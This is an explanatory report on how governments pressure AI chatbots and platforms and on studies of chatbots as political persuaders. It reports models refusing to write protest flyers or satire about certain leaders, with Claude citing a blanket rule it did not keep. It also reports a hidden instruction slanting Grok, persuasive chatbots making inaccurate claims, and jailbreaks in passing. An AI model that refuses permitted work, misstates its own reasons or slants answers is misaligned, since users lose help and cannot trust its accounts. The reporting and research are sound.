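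FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson says the policy protects consumers who expect accuracy, according to SAN's *FTC takes aim at AI bias*. The draft also singles out a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems, arguing that complying with it could make a chatbot deceptive. According to PPC Land, Colorado's legislature had already voted in May to replace that law with a milder one that takes effect in January 2027, but a footnote in the draft says the new version raises many of the same concerns.

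Groups that rarely agree oppose the draft. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth (Noble and Tsukayama 2026, *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*). The business-friendly Washington Legal Foundation warns of a "Federal Truth Commission" in *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026). The best answer to both is that the FTC would be enforcing companies' own promises, and a company that advertises neutrality while secretly training its chatbot to be partisan misleads people. An evenly applied policy would have covered the hidden instruction in February 2025 that told Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump. But someone at the FTC would have to decide which answers count as neutral, and after Moody a court may well refuse to let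 the government do that.

The FTC's draft policy statement on AI bias creates no new legal duties, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes. Moriarty (2026) adds in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the draft hardly makes the argument Trump had asked for, that federal law overrides state AI laws. In late September, the lawyer Anthony DiResta still described it as a proposal in *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*. Even without new legal duties, a company that fears an investigation may adjust its chatbot.

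National security law gives the government more power over AI companies. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it let them return on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October article in Lawfare, argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although the president's order that month had disclaimed one. The episode is not evidence of interference with political speech, since export controls exist to keep dangerous technology from foreign adversaries and a government may have good reasons to hold back a powerful model. But it shows that officials can take a leading assistant off the market for almost three weeks without first winning in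 court, which gives AI companies a strong reason to avoid offending them on any subject.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union has written its demands into a law, the Digital Services Act, which places special duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year they must assess "systemic risks", including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, public debate and elections, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. For example, a platform that found thousands of fake accounts promoting a candidate might change how it ranks posts or hire more moderators who speak the local language. Independent auditors check their compliance, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

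The act is meant to make companies answer for dangers that their own designs create. Critics, including the Trump administration, say that words like "public debate" are so vague that companies will delete lawful posts, perhaps worldwide, to avoid a fine. The Commission replies that the act defines no new kind of illegal speech and gives users a right to an explanation and an appeal when a platform removes their posts. Both points are fair. The act's weakest part is that the Commission decides whether a company has done enough, and its members are politicians nominated by national governments.

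The critics' best example is a letter from Thierry Breton, then the commissioner in charge of the act. He published it on 12 August 2024, hours before Musk was to interview Trump, then a presidential candidate, on X. The letter reminded Musk of his duty to limit the "amplification of harmful content", cited the ongoing riots in Britain, and said Breton would use every tool available to protect EU citizens. Many readers saw it as a warning about the interview. The Commission said the next day that Breton had not cleared the letter's timing or wording with its president or his colleagues. The interview went ahead, and nobody punished X for it. Breton left office a month later after losing the Commission president's support. In December 2025 the United States barred him from entering the country.

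In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its only fine against the company up to early 2026, for three failures of transparency that had little to do with opinions. X sold blue check marks that misled people about who had been verified, kept an inadequate public archive of advertisements and obstructed researchers' access to data. Before the fine was announced, Vice President JD Vance described it as punishment for refusing to censor. Outsiders would need access to X's data to find out whether Musk has boosted his own posts, so this part of the Digital Services Act could expose political interference by an owner. X appealed in February 2026. The fine equals about 3% of what SpaceX earned in the third quarter of 2026, which is too little to force Musk to do anything. In January 2026 the Commission also began to investigate Grok and its role in choosing posts for X's feed.

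In August 2026 the Commission extended the special duties to ChatGPT. OpenAI had reported about 120 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search feature. The duties take effect four months after a company receives notice, so OpenAI is only now coming under them. A risk assessment for a chatbot will have to cover slanted answers as well as illegal posts. The objection about vague terms will be harder to dismiss for ChatGPT because OpenAI, unlike a platform, produces the answers itself.

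### Who stopped the officials

American courts have been good at blocking written rules but poor at dealing with threats. Florida and Texas passed laws that judges could read and suspend. Biden's staff sent emails that the plaintiffs saw only after they sued, and Carr made his remarks on a podcast, so neither produced an order that a user could easily challenge. The courts also did nothing when a president suspended an act of Congress for a year, partly because the companies that the act threatened welcomed the delay.

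Publicity worked for Kimmel because he had millions of fans who could cancel a subscription. A nurse whose post about vaccines was quietly demoted in 2021 had no such audience and probably never knew. Rival companies helped when the regulator had no authority over one of them, as with YouTube in Colbert's case. They help less against a government that can pressure all of them.

The Biden administration's campaign against vaccine posts had faded by the time voters replaced the administration in 2024. Trump's officials had their own complaints and used stronger tools to press them. From January 2027, a Democratic Congress can make these officials explain their actions at public hearings, but it will need Trump's signature to change the law.

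An official's threats usually lose their force when the official leaves office, but a change of ownership isn't automatically reversed. The Ellisons can keep CBS, and the new investors can keep their half of TikTok's American business, long after Trump's term ends in January 2029.

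## How state control of speech reaches chatbots

American officials have mostly put informal pressure on AI companies, while China's government writes its demands into law. State control of speech can also affect a chatbot without any order to its maker, because in some languages governments have written or censored much of the text that models learn from. Chinese law binds only the companies that China can punish, but articles scripted by the Chinese state also appear in the training data of American models.

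### What Chinese law requires

Since August 2023, the Chinese government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) have required anyone offering a chatbot to the public in mainland China to "adhere to the core socialist values". The twelve official values include democracy, freedom and patriotism, and in practice the Communist Party decides what they mean. The measures also forbid content that incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system. They do not cover services unavailable to the mainland public, so a Chinese company could legally sell an uncensored model abroad.

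The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025, sets numerical thresholds for these duties. Before collecting text from a website or other source, a developer must check a sample and reject the source if more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy". At least 90% of the finished model's answers in a test must be free of 31 listed risks, which range from subversion to discrimination. The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or designed to draw out banned content, and it must answer all others. The 90% threshold applies to the model's raw output, so a developer can add a separate filter to catch some of the remaining failures. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu helped to draft the standard. Its translators at Georgetown University doubt that the government can enforce the stricter parts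 while Chinese companies compete to release new models.

According to press reports collected by Ball and Hackemann (2026) in *Position*, Chinese developers comply with state speech controls partly by removing text containing banned keywords before training. The internet regulator reportedly requires them to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, as well as 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Some companies also check answers as the model generates them. Journalists saw Yi-large produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

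### Audits of DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 for anyone to download. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues asked R1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o the same political questions in Chinese. R1's answer was more favourable to China 99% of the time.

The slant also appears in English. In March 2026 Meta's Oversight Board asked two DeepSeek models for yes-or-no opinions on Chinese leaders and institutions, such as whether they were doing a good job. The newer model, V3, took the government's side in all 60 of its answers, and R1 did so in 84% of its 56, according to the Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). R1 sided with Turkey's government in only 2% of its answers, so it does not defer to strong governments in general. The Board ran both models on Google's cloud service with the optional content filters off,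 so the slant comes from the models themselves. Foreigners who use them therefore get the Party's view even though Chinese law does not require it.

DeepSeek does well on subjects that matter less to the Party. *When chatbots become 'answer engines'* (Mehmeti, 2026) describes a 2025 test of 100 questions about Kosovo, the wider Balkans and other disputed territories. DeepSeek and ChatGPT were the most accurate, while Alice, a Russian assistant, refused or dodged the most questions. A user who finds DeepSeek reliable on Kosovo may well trust it on Taiwan too.

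Outsiders can undo some of the censorship by retraining the downloadable model. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. But most people use the version their app provides.

### Orders in Turkey, India and Vietnam

Governments that have no control over a model's training can still object to its answers. In July 2025, Grok posted vulgar insults about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey, where insulting the president is a crime. A court in Ankara then blocked some of Grok's posts in the country, and prosecutors opened an investigation.

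In February 2024, when asked whether Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, Google's Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies as fascist. A minister said the answer violated India's internet rules and criminal code, according to GZERO Media's *A warning from India*. In March the government told companies to get its permission before releasing undertested models, but it dropped the demand two weeks later. Google also stopped Gemini from answering questions about India's coming election, but it did the same in other countries, so the minister's complaint may not have been the reason.

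Vietnam's government has reportedly tried to shape AI models to fit its political agenda. Ball and Hackemann list it with Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran.

Court orders and ministers' complaints are much weaker than China's rules. They are public, apply in one country, and come after people have read the chatbot's answer. They would matter far more if a company responded by making its model avoid the subject everywhere.

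### Alignment methods as a censor's tools

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. To stop a model from giving bomb-making instructions, for example, engineers can collect requests for them, pair each with a refusal, and train the model on these pairs until it refuses similar requests. They can stop it from discussing Tiananmen Square in the same way, changing only the examples. Ball and Hackemann conclude that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a toolkit for censors.

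Improvements in alignment can help censors. Users sometimes get around a model's restrictions with "jailbreaks", prompts that bypass its training, much as Chinese internet users get around the Great Firewall with VPNs. Research that makes models resist jailbreaks also makes censorship harder to evade. Some newer methods train a model on a written set of principles instead of human ratings of its answers, so changing the model's politics may require little more than editing the principles and retraining.

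One reply is that governments can censor AI in other ways, such as banning foreign models, and that courts in democracies would stop many abuses. Ball and Hackemann discuss this reply. They do not want the research to stop, because unaligned models can help criminals and have harmed suicidal users. They call for more openness about training, independent tests for political suppression, and competition between models.

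Withholding alignment research would do little to hinder China now, because the main methods have been public for years and DeepSeek invented one of the popular training algorithms. The argument for withholding it is more convincing for subtle bias than for refusals. Users who get a refusal at least learn that the subject is forbidden, whereas better alignment methods would let a censor slant answers without the embarrassing side effects that exposed the changes to Grok.

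### Chinese state articles in training data

China's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripts to print. Waight and colleagues combined 530,694 articles based on such scripts with 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They call both "state-coordinated media", meaning news text that a government has written or selected, whether or not it carries a label. They then ran six studies to test whether this text affects chatbots.

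They first looked for copies in CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training language models, which includes about 189 million documents in Chinese. A page matched an article if the two shared enough five-word sequences. For example, if each contained 100 different sequences, they had to share at least 20. About 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese documents. For pages that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

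The matching pages were 12 times as common as pages containing text from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Counting only the pages on Wikipedia's own site raises the ratio to 41 to one, but this exaggerates the difference, because the count for state articles includes copies anywhere on the web.

AI companies do not publish their training data, so the second study tested whether commercial models could reproduce state articles. The researchers took 1,000 distinctive 20-word phrases from the articles, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether it completed the phrase almost exactly. The models did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The models were therefore probably trained on the articles or copies of them, but this does not show that the articles changed their answers.

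In the third study, researchers tested this with Llama 2 13B, a small Meta model that had seen hardly any Chinese. They trained copies of it on scripted articles, on other state-controlled news about similar topics, or on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then asked each copy 144 questions about Chinese politics and had GPT-4o judge whether its answer was more favourable to the government than the original model's. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the score was almost 80%, where 50% would mean no change. After 64,000, the model denied that China was an autocracy and called it a democratic country, while the copy trained on ordinary web pages still called it autocratic.

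This is good evidence that scripted articles can change a model's political answers, but it doesn't show how much they have changed the answers of commercial models. The small model was trained on the articles last, when training tends to have the most influence, and with little other Chinese text to balance them. The score also measures only how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much.

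If state articles have affected commercial models, the models' answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English, because a model draws more heavily on text in the language of the question. In the fourth study, researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that nine human judges could not tell which language each was originally in. On questions about China, the judges picked the answer originally in Chinese as more favourable to China 75% of the time, compared with 53%, close to chance, on questions about other subjects. With an AI model as the judge, the figures for questions about China were 69% for Claude Sonnet, 73% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that people had asked online.

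The fourth and fifth studies vary the language of the question, but they do not show why the answers differ. People who write in Chinese may be more favourable to China than people who write in English, even without a government script. The Llama experiment suggests that this is only part of the explanation, because ordinary Chinese web pages also made the model more favourable to China, but less so than scripted articles did.

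The last study compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models favoured its government when they answered in the national language rather than in English. This is only a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways. But the pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so the explanation can't just be that models describe all governments more favourably in some languages.

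The commercial models in these studies dated from 2023 and 2024. Solomon Messing, a co-author, has since led a repeat of the work on newer models. All of them still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and they could complete the state phrases much more often than the old models could. Across 38 countries, lower press freedom was strongly associated with more favourable answers (a correlation of −0.89). Of nine models, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the most favourable answers about China in both languages, and even in English it used official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy".

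### Whom chatbots refuse to criticise

The Oversight Board, which Meta funds through an independent trust, tested whether models apply one country's speech laws to everyone. In March 2026 it asked ten models from six companies to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about governments and their leaders. Five of the places punish such criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five rarely or never do (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The models refused 34% of the requests about places that punish criticism and 14% of those about the others.

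The table shows how many times, out of five, three of the models refused to write a flyer against a named leader. The Board calls the first model Claude Sonnet 4, but it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, China | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |
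| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Donald Trump, United States | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles III, United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude sometimes said that it did not write such material about any political leader, and then wrote it about Trump. Gemini's reasoning about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia usually mentioned laws against insulting the monarch. The Board warns that a model's account of its own reasons is unreliable.

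State articles in the training data are probably not the main cause of these refusals. Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive countries, while Gemini 3 Flash, from the same company, refused none. Grok 4 Fast also refused none, and GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter for both groups of countries. Such large differences between models trained on much the same internet text suggest that post-training matters more. The Board says it cannot determine the cause.

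The models do not seem to follow the law closely either. Taiwan protects free speech, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, above at least one country that jails critics. The models may have learned to be careful about any place that people often describe as politically sensitive. Although Turkey's authorities had acted against Grok eight months earlier, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama wrote every flyer against Erdoğan.

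The Board sent its requests from Australia, but its test does not quite support its conclusion that somebody planning a protest in Brisbane against the Saudi government might get less help. Each flyer request placed the protest in the country concerned, without specifying the user's location. The models may therefore have given less help because a user in Bangkok, for example, could go to prison. In a related test, the models had to say whether there were good reasons to join a protest. When they said no about a restrictive country, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for the other countries. It is reasonable to consider the user's safety, but a model could write the flyer and add a warning.

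Meta declined to comment, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond, according to *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026). *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also had not responded to questions about the study by Waight and colleagues. Several of the companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

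### Why the influence can outlast the censor

Articles that newspapers printed under a government's orders stay online after it loses power. Only 12% of the pages that matched Chinese state articles were on sites the researchers recognised as government or news sites. The rest were scattered across the web, where nobody is likely to take them down. CulturaX comes from Common Crawl, an archive of 17 years of web pages, so developers can keep training models on an article after the original has disappeared. The archive doesn't include criticism that people were too frightened to write or that censors deleted before it could be copied.

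Hungary may provide a test, since the training data for future models will still include the state news agency's reports from Orbán's years in power. In several years, researchers could check whether chatbots still describe his government more favorably in Hungarian than in English.

The economics of news make the imbalance worse. State media do not need subscribers, so they tend to leave their articles open to everyone. Independent publishers increasingly block the software that collects training data, because AI companies use their work without paying and the traffic can overwhelm their sites. A founder of Global Voices, a non-profit news site, writes in Prospect that the site had to shut out visitors from entire countries after such software knocked it offline. Each publisher has good reason to block this software, but together they raise the proportion of propaganda in the data used to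 train models.

The influence also reaches people whom the censor cannot. Training Llama on scripted Chinese articles made its answers more favourable to China even in Japanese and in the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan. Someone in Beijing who uses a VPN to reach ChatGPT may still get the official view, though probably in a milder form, since R1 was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on nearly every question.

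Waight and colleagues found no evidence that governments had planned any of this, but some may now be trying to do it deliberately. The Prospect article describes the "Pravda network", a large group of websites that publish AI-generated pro-Kremlin stories, apparently so that language models will absorb them. Such stories cost almost nothing to produce, but disproving them requires work by reporters.

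These studies measured what models write, not what readers come to believe. The effect on public opinion could be small, especially where people have other sources. It is likely to be largest on obscure subjects in languages with little independent news, where both models and readers have few sources besides the official version.

### Three possible remedies

Source labels would show people when an answer relies on state media. Labeling is practical when an assistant searches the web, because it can mark pages from China's state news agency. Labeling what a model learned in training is much harder, because the model keeps no record of where it learned a claim. Developers could label the training documents, but a list of official websites would miss most copies of state articles. Finding those copies requires comparing pages with known state articles, as Waight and colleagues did, and few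 countries have a comparable collection of such articles.

Developers could also filter the data. Removing all 3.1 million matching pages would take out less than 2% of a model's Chinese text, but almost a quarter of its text on some political subjects. The model would then have less information about what the Chinese government says and does, and it would still be trained on other state-controlled news, which also shifted Llama's answers. The AI researcher Carlos Carrasco-Farré suggested a gentler option to Tang, which is to count all the copies of a story as one. If a collection holds 1,000 copies of a ministry's denial and ten independent reports, the denial makes up 99% of the pages, but only 9% if it is counted once. Ordinary software for removing duplicates is not enough, because the makers of CulturaX had already used it and slightly different versions of the state articles remained.

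Filtering also requires someone to decide what counts as propaganda. A broad rule against state media could exclude the BBC, and a government could demand the removal of whatever it considers foreign propaganda. China's 5% limit is already a data filter of this kind.

Cross-language checks are the cheapest remedy, and outsiders can run them without a company's help. A tester asks the same question in two languages, translates the answers and compares them. But the English answer may have its own slant, so a difference does not show which answer is closer to the truth. A company could also hide the influence by having the model translate every question into English first, so that the answers match. The check also works badly on a model that is biased in every language. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, is strongly favourable to China in both Chinese and English, so testers also have to compare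 it with models from other countries.

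## Chatbots as political persuaders

A chatbot's slanted answer matters politically only if it changes what people think or do. Researchers have tested this mainly by paying people to discuss politics with an AI and asking for their views before and after. A single conversation typically moves opinion on a policy by about ten points on a 100-point scale. Most of that change fades within months, and campaigns struggle to get voters to talk to a chatbot. Many voters ask political questions of the assistants they already use, but the effect of a slant in those answers is much less certain.

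### AI against champion debaters

The toughest test so far ran from October 2025 to May 2026. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. Each participant then exchanged messages with a partner for about 14 minutes and rated their agreement again. The partner, either a human or an AI model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, argued for the proposal. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human or AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

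AI moved opinion by about 13 points, more than any group of humans did, even though the humans had good reasons to try hard. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a £1,000 prize. The professional canvassers earned £140 an hour.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
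| 132 random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Afterwards, they made more factual claims, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

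AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to the debaters' length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants were bad at spotting false claims, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. Limiting the length and speed of messages might remove AI's lead over the best humans, but a campaign could still use AI to talk to every voter about as persuasively as a champion debater.

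In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked participants for their views again. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A two-point effect after so long is unusual for any kind of political persuasion, but it would not keep a government in power unless it were repeatedly renewed.

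### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

In an earlier and much larger project, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues varied the AI itself. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025) reported three experiments with 76,977 participants in the UK, using 19 models and 707 political issues. The average set-up moved opinion by 9.4 points. After a month, 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

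Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. In the most effective method, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one most likely to change the person's mind. This made a small, freely available model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, 27% more than models simply told to be persuasive. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added only about 1.6 points.

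Personalisation added less than half a point, although the models knew people's starting opinions and, in some versions, their age, sex and party. This is some reassurance about campaigns tailored to individuals, one of the dangers 80,000 Hours describes, though a model with years of someone's private messages might do better. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had also found no clear gain from tailoring. It found no clear gain from interaction either, whereas in the larger British experiments a conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message.

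The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Fact-checking software, which largely agreed with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, its accuracy dropped from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combination of methods moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start, and 30% of its claims were inaccurate. Telling a model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims were probably a by-product, perhaps of models running out of accurate facts when they had to produce 25.

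Instructing a model to use facts does not always make it more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested this instruction on four models in the United States. It made GPT-4.1 clearly less persuasive and made little difference to the others.

### Votes, petitions and donations

People change their minds about a policy more easily than about a presidential candidate. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in conversations with more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the candidate the chatbot argued for rose by only 2–3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. Chatbots used by Lin's team moved opinion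 by more than ten points on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts.

Lin and colleagues also ran experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where the chatbots shifted opponents of a candidate by up to 10 points. About one in ten participants in those countries changed their stated vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States, according to AFP's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. David Rand, a senior author, told AFP that the models were probably copying a pattern in their training data. The chatbots had these effects even though participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

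The American effect was probably small because voters already knew a lot about Trump and Harris. If so, chatbots should have the most influence over contests that get little news coverage. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), several voters said they rely on chatbots for such contests.

Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with campaign-style videos. A conversation with a chatbot raised the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, and a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5 points. The chatbot was more persuasive per person, but the conversation took far more of people's attention, and a campaign can show a short advertisement to millions of people who never agreed to a discussion.

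AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask British adults to add their names and email addresses to real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. In the first, they also raised the amount people gave the petition's sponsor from a bonus payment by about £0.08.

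The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most petition signatures. Concentrating on facts about the issue worked well for changing attitudes but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. Nazi radio also had its clearest effects on people who were already sympathetic. A ruling party with a persuasive chatbot might therefore gain more by getting its supporters to vote, donate or join than by converting its opponents, and opinion surveys would miss much of that gain.

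In the later contest with human experts, AI also raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did. Participants could give away up to £1. When the researchers offered them a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

### Correcting false beliefs

The same kind of conversation can bring people closer to the facts. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had a chatbot argue with individual Americans about a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell by about a fifth on average and remained lower two months later. The chatbot could answer the specific evidence each person found convincing, which a general fact-check cannot do.

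But language models have also convinced people to believe conspiracy theories, according to another study led by Costello, from 2026, which Hackenburg and colleagues cite in their paper on the contest with human experts. They also cite research which found that talking to an AI increased political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet. Whether such conversations leave the public better informed depends on who instructs the model and on what people would otherwise have read.

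A chatbot's ability to correct misconceptions also depends on whether people trust it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), GPT-4.1 tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic misconceptions by arguing for the consensus view of academic economists. It was less persuasive when people had heard that it was politically biased. This should limit the influence of an assistant with a known slant. It also gives politicians an easy defence against an accurate assistant, since they can call it biased whether or not it is.

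### From a paid survey to a real campaign

Several campaigns in the 2026 midterms used AI to hold text conversations with voters, which provides some evidence on how many people will talk to a campaign's chatbot. One Democratic firm, Vector Political, told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*) that it had sent over 3 million messages, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or one for about 1.2% of messages. In most states, campaigns do not have to tell voters that they are texting with an AI.

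A rough calculation shows how much of a survey effect could survive in such a campaign:

votes gained = messages × share who talk × share who switch × share of the effect left on election day × share that survives the other side's replies

Suppose a campaign sends 3 million messages in one state and 35,000 people respond. If one in 25 of them changes their vote, as in the American experiment, the campaign gains 1,400 votes. If the conversations take place a month before the election and only a third of the effect lasts, about 470 remain. If the other party wins back half of those with its own messages, about 230 remain. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by twice that, about 470 votes. The campaign would have had to be about 25 times as large to reverse Joe Biden's 2020 win in Georgia.

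The campaign could do better by texting people in the last few days, before the effect fades, or by choosing a local contest in which voters know little about the candidates. It could do worse because people who answer a campaign's text may already have firm views, and many will stop replying long before the 14 minutes participants in the British study spent. The calculation leaves out supporters whom the chatbot persuades to vote at all. Vector's figures count conversations, so they do not measure how many votes the technology changed.

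Most of the loss comes from the small share of voters who talk to the chatbot. Making the model twice as persuasive would double the gain, but reaching half of voters instead of 1.2% would multiply it by more than 40. General-purpose assistants could reach that many voters because people start the conversations themselves.

### Slanted help with ordinary tasks

In an October 2026 Pew Research Center survey, only 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about that year's elections, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). The newspaper also describes a Yale study of about 2,500 people who used chatbots at least weekly and lived in states with Senate races. When the researchers let them ask a chatbot anything about the election, 36% asked for help choosing a candidate.

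The assistants often recommended candidates once users had described their views. ChatGPT did so in 79% of these conversations and Claude in 40%. When users revealed nothing about their views, only Grok recommended candidates with any regularity, in 14% of conversations. The study did not test whether the recommendations were accurate or biased. An assistant that matches candidates to a voter's priorities has to decide which priorities to ask about and which parts of a candidate's record to mention, and either choice could introduce bias.

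Slanted AI answers can change people's opinions even when nobody has asked for an argument. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on disputed topics. Some pages included an AI summary that emphasised either health benefits or health harms. Readers' attitudes, intentions and policy support moved towards the summary's position, and attitudes moved further when the summary was at the top of the page.

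Writing assistants can have a similar effect. In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2025) asked people to write about subjects such as the death penalty while software suggested sentence endings that favoured one side. Across 2,582 participants, opinions moved towards that side, and most people did not notice the bias. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that the shift was nearly half a point on a five-point scale and appeared even in people who accepted none of the suggestions. As a share of the scale, that is close to the effect of a deliberately persuasive conversation, though the issues and methods differ too much for an exact comparison.

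*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) describes a third experiment, in which participants used an assistant with an undisclosed position on defence spending. Most trusted the assistant and treated it as neutral. Some moved towards its position, including moderates whose assistant favoured cuts.

Some chatbots may push different users in different directions. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on society, told NPR that a chatbot may select facts that reinforce a user's existing leanings, so the user becomes more confident without learning much. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested this with scripted users who differed only in their stated politics. Grok accommodated conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. An assistant that reinforces every user's views would harden existing divisions without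 favouring a particular ruler, but one that accommodates only one side could favour a ruler. Auditors would miss this behaviour if they always posed as the same kind of user.

Mistakes can affect elections too. Researchers put voters' questions to seven chatbots and search tools in October 2026, and 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan that were later than the real ones. Anthropic replied that the researchers had run some tests through its developer service, where some safeguards may have been off. The researchers said they got similar results from the ordinary website. Nothing suggests that these errors were deliberate, but a chatbot's owner who wanted to lower turnout in certain districts could introduce similar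 errors and make them look accidental.

### Many rivals or one dominant assistant

If two parties have equally good chatbots, each can answer the other's arguments. In Kunievsky's model, cheap persuasion also makes each side's gains easier to undo. The success of the small retrained model suggests a party could build a persuasive chatbot without permission from a large AI company. Small parties and charities might gain the most, because they cannot afford professional canvassers.

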